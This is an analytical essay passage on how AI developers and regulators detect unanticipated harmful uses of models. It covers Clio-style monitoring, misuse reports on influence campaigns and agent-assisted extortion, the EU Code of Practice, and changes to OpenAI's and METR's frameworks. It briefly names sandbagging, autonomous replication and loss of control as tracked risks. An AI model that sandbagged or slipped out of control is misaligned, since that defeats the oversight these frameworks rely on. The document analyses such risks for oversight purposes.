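The fourth step protects privacy by hiding rare uses. Suppose Clio samples a million conversations and drops clusters of fewer than 1,000. A use that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 100 times, so staff won't see it as a separate cluster. Clio may drop it or absorb it into a larger cluster, such as help with travel photographs. The Good–Turing estimate depends on the kinds of use that appear only once, which this step hides first. A developer could have software count them before hiding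 them, since the count alone would identify nobody.

Urania, a later tool that Google researchers presented in 2025, adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published results. This strengthens the privacy guarantee but makes rare uses even harder to see. Another later method, which Anthropic has tried, summarises an agent's individual sessions and then summarises those summaries. This can expose an operation such as a click farm, where no single click is suspicious.

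Someone still has to recognise that a cluster is dangerous. If thousands of people ask where their holiday pictures were taken, a stalker who asks about a stranger's picture will probably end up in the same cluster.

### Uses that investigators found in deployment

Developers also publish reports on misuse they have found. In April 2025, Anthropic described a business that ran political influence campaigns for paying clients. The business used Claude to write posts and to decide when each of more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had defined persuasive ability by how convincing a model's content was. A model that was very good at managing fake accounts could score low on a test based on that definition.

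Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The agent helped break into networks, which evaluators already test for. It also chose which files to steal and used the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. The last step is ordinary financial analysis, so a test of hacking skill would not normally include it.

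These reports show that a use exists, but not how common it is. A company can only report the operations it has noticed, and it chooses which of those to publish.

Incident reports from users, employees and victims can reveal uses that a company's own monitoring misses. They are often incomplete, because a fraud victim may not know that the fraudster used AI, and the company may have deleted the conversation before anyone complains. The public noticed o3's ability to work out where photographs were taken before any formal channel did.

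### Harm that comes before discovery

Monitoring usually finds a harmful use after someone has tried it. METR's sample safety framework acknowledges that a developer may ban users "only after significant harm has already occurred". It also notes that people can split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests to several models, so no single company sees the whole plan.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, argues more optimistically that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. The argument applies to models that stay on the company's servers, because the company can withdraw them. It is plausible for fraud and most hacking, which criminals repeat many times, but weaker for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

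Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much harder to monitor because the developer doesn't see the conversations. The developer can still look for signs of misuse in public forums, shared code and captured malware. Outside researchers can examine these models without permission, which may help them find new uses, but the developer can do little to stop those uses because it can't take back the copies.

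Staged release is meant to limit the damage by giving a few people access first. But finding no harmful uses in the first stage is weak evidence about what the public will do, because a small group may not discover much. Suppose one user in 10,000 would discover a certain harmful use in the first week. The chance that at least one of the first 1,000 users finds it is about 10%, compared with over 99% for 50,000 users. If the developer chooses the first users for their trustworthiness, they may also be the least likely to try anything harmful.

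### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale threats to such things as public health, security and fundamental rights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these obligations. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

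Measure 3.2 requires signatories to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It does not formally require task-based evaluations, which it lists only as an example method, alongside red teaming and uplift studies.

The measure doesn't specify how much open-ended testing to do or who should do it. The testing is meant to improve the signatory's understanding of a risk it has already identified. Someone studying cyberattacks might find a new kind of attack this way, but signatories don't have to explore uses unrelated to the identified risks. They identify new risks in an earlier step, Measure 2.1, by considering outside research, past incidents and what they have learned from monitoring released models.

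Measure 3.5 covers that monitoring. Signatories must gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances and effects. The suggested methods include:

- rewards for reporting flaws, and anonymous reporting channels
- privacy-preserving analysis of what users ask and what the model answers, which could include tools like Clio
- watching public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use

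Signatories must consider the suggestions but can choose among them. They must, however, give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and let them see the model's reasoning where it is available. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

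A signatory doesn't have to provide this access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an established model for the same risk. Under METR's sample framework (August 2025), a developer would check that there are no materially different risk scenarios, that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and that no other known change increases the risk. A model with an unlisted dangerous ability could pass all three checks and avoid the outside scrutiny that might have revealed that ability.

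If monitoring shows that a risk has become unacceptable, the Code requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Signatories must also run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, which can include when it gains a new affordance. A test at that point would be close to the fresh audit that Sharkey and colleagues recommended.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission would not be able to demand information, examine models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. Signing is also voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

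Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains how they ran their evaluations and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This should let officials confirm that open-ended testing took place. They would learn little from five samples about the quality of a search that ran to thousands of conversations, but the AI Office can ask for more.

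Officials also need time to look for new dangers themselves. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that this was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, because its few staff faced constant urgent deadlines. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for a foresight unit and for expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people.

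### OpenAI's "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI once made a broader promise than the Code does. Its 2023 framework tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified yet.

In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, called "paranoia" one of its guiding principles. He explained that you can carefully evaluate the things that are natural to check and still miss something important.

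OpenAI planned to follow new research, monitor misuse and regularly consider whether to add a risk category. It also ran a public contest asking people to identify unusual but plausible dangers. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the prizes were $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries.

Each of the four named categories had a scale from "low" to "critical", and OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The unknown unknowns had no scale, so this rule could not block a release over them.

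The April 2025 version dropped the explicit mention of unknown unknowns. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** evaluators can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
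4. **Net new:** people could not already cause it, in that way and on that scale, with the tools available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent or repair it.

A danger that nobody has thought of fails the first two criteria. The new version also has "Research Categories" for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria, such as sandbagging or autonomous replication, but OpenAI has already identified these too. OpenAI says it will update the tracked list periodically and whenever it learns "significant new information".

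Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the old category was meant to treat such risks as a threat without having to identify them first. He considers revising the framework once a danger becomes known a completely different approach. He thinks it is hopeless to defend only against moves you can lay out in detail, especially when the opponent may be a very capable AI.

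In a footnote, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the removal, saying that the category "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The contest shows that OpenAI did not ignore it entirely, but the charge that it never made sense is harder to answer. Mowshowitz himself once rated GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.2 for unknown unknowns, on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). It was the highest of his five ratings for the model, but nobody else could check it because there was no agreed way to calculate it.

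Both critics could be right. A company can't measure a danger it hasn't identified, but it can commit to looking for one. It could promise a certain number of hours of open-ended testing, publish how often testers were still finding new uses when the testing ended, and say what kind of discovery would delay a release. The 2023 version promised a search but set no such terms, and the 2025 version removed the promise.

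OpenAI adopted the 2025 version just before releasing o3. Keeping the category would probably not have led the company to test whether o3 could help a stalker, because the 2023 version was also limited to catastrophes. It defined these as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or many people killed or severely harmed.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations, including those under the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework uses a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It covers the four risks that the Code makes compulsory. Its section on risk analysis describes evaluations of "the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling" and does not mention open-ended testing.

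Developers now rely heavily on monitoring to find unexpected dangers. OpenAI lists automated detection, reports from employees and users, and notifications from regulators or the press as ways it might learn of an incident. For harmful manipulation, the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which need time and many accounts. But relying on monitoring also means that the public encounters a new method before the company does.

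### METR's sample frameworks

METR based its first sample framework mainly on the third draft of the EU Code and included a separate section on exploratory evaluation and open-ended red teaming. The framework's imaginary developer promises to test for unanticipated capabilities, investigate new pathways to systemic risk, and study how well its own evaluation methods work. It also promises to use its findings in risk assessments and later tests, and to share the results with the authorities where appropriate.

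The separate section disappeared after the EU published the final Code. The summary of the August 2025 sample includes a commitment to open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours, but the sample's list of evaluation methods omits it. METR's November 2025 sample lists open-ended testing first among eight methods to be used "as appropriate". This is weaker than the Code, which requires open-ended testing.

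METR says that these samples do not necessarily represent its ideal framework, so the change probably reflects the Code's wording more than a change of mind about exploration. But a developer that copied the later version could end up doing less open-ended testing. As one of eight methods, it competes with the others for the same team's time, and a team with a release deadline may find a fixed set of tasks easier to finish. A separate section makes it more likely that someone is assigned to explore and has to report what they find.

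The first sample also required a partial or complete reassessment when "new usage patterns emerge that were not accounted for in prior assessments". If OpenAI had been following that rule in April 2025, people's posts about using o3 on their photographs could have prompted a reassessment within days, provided the company regarded finding strangers as a systemic risk.
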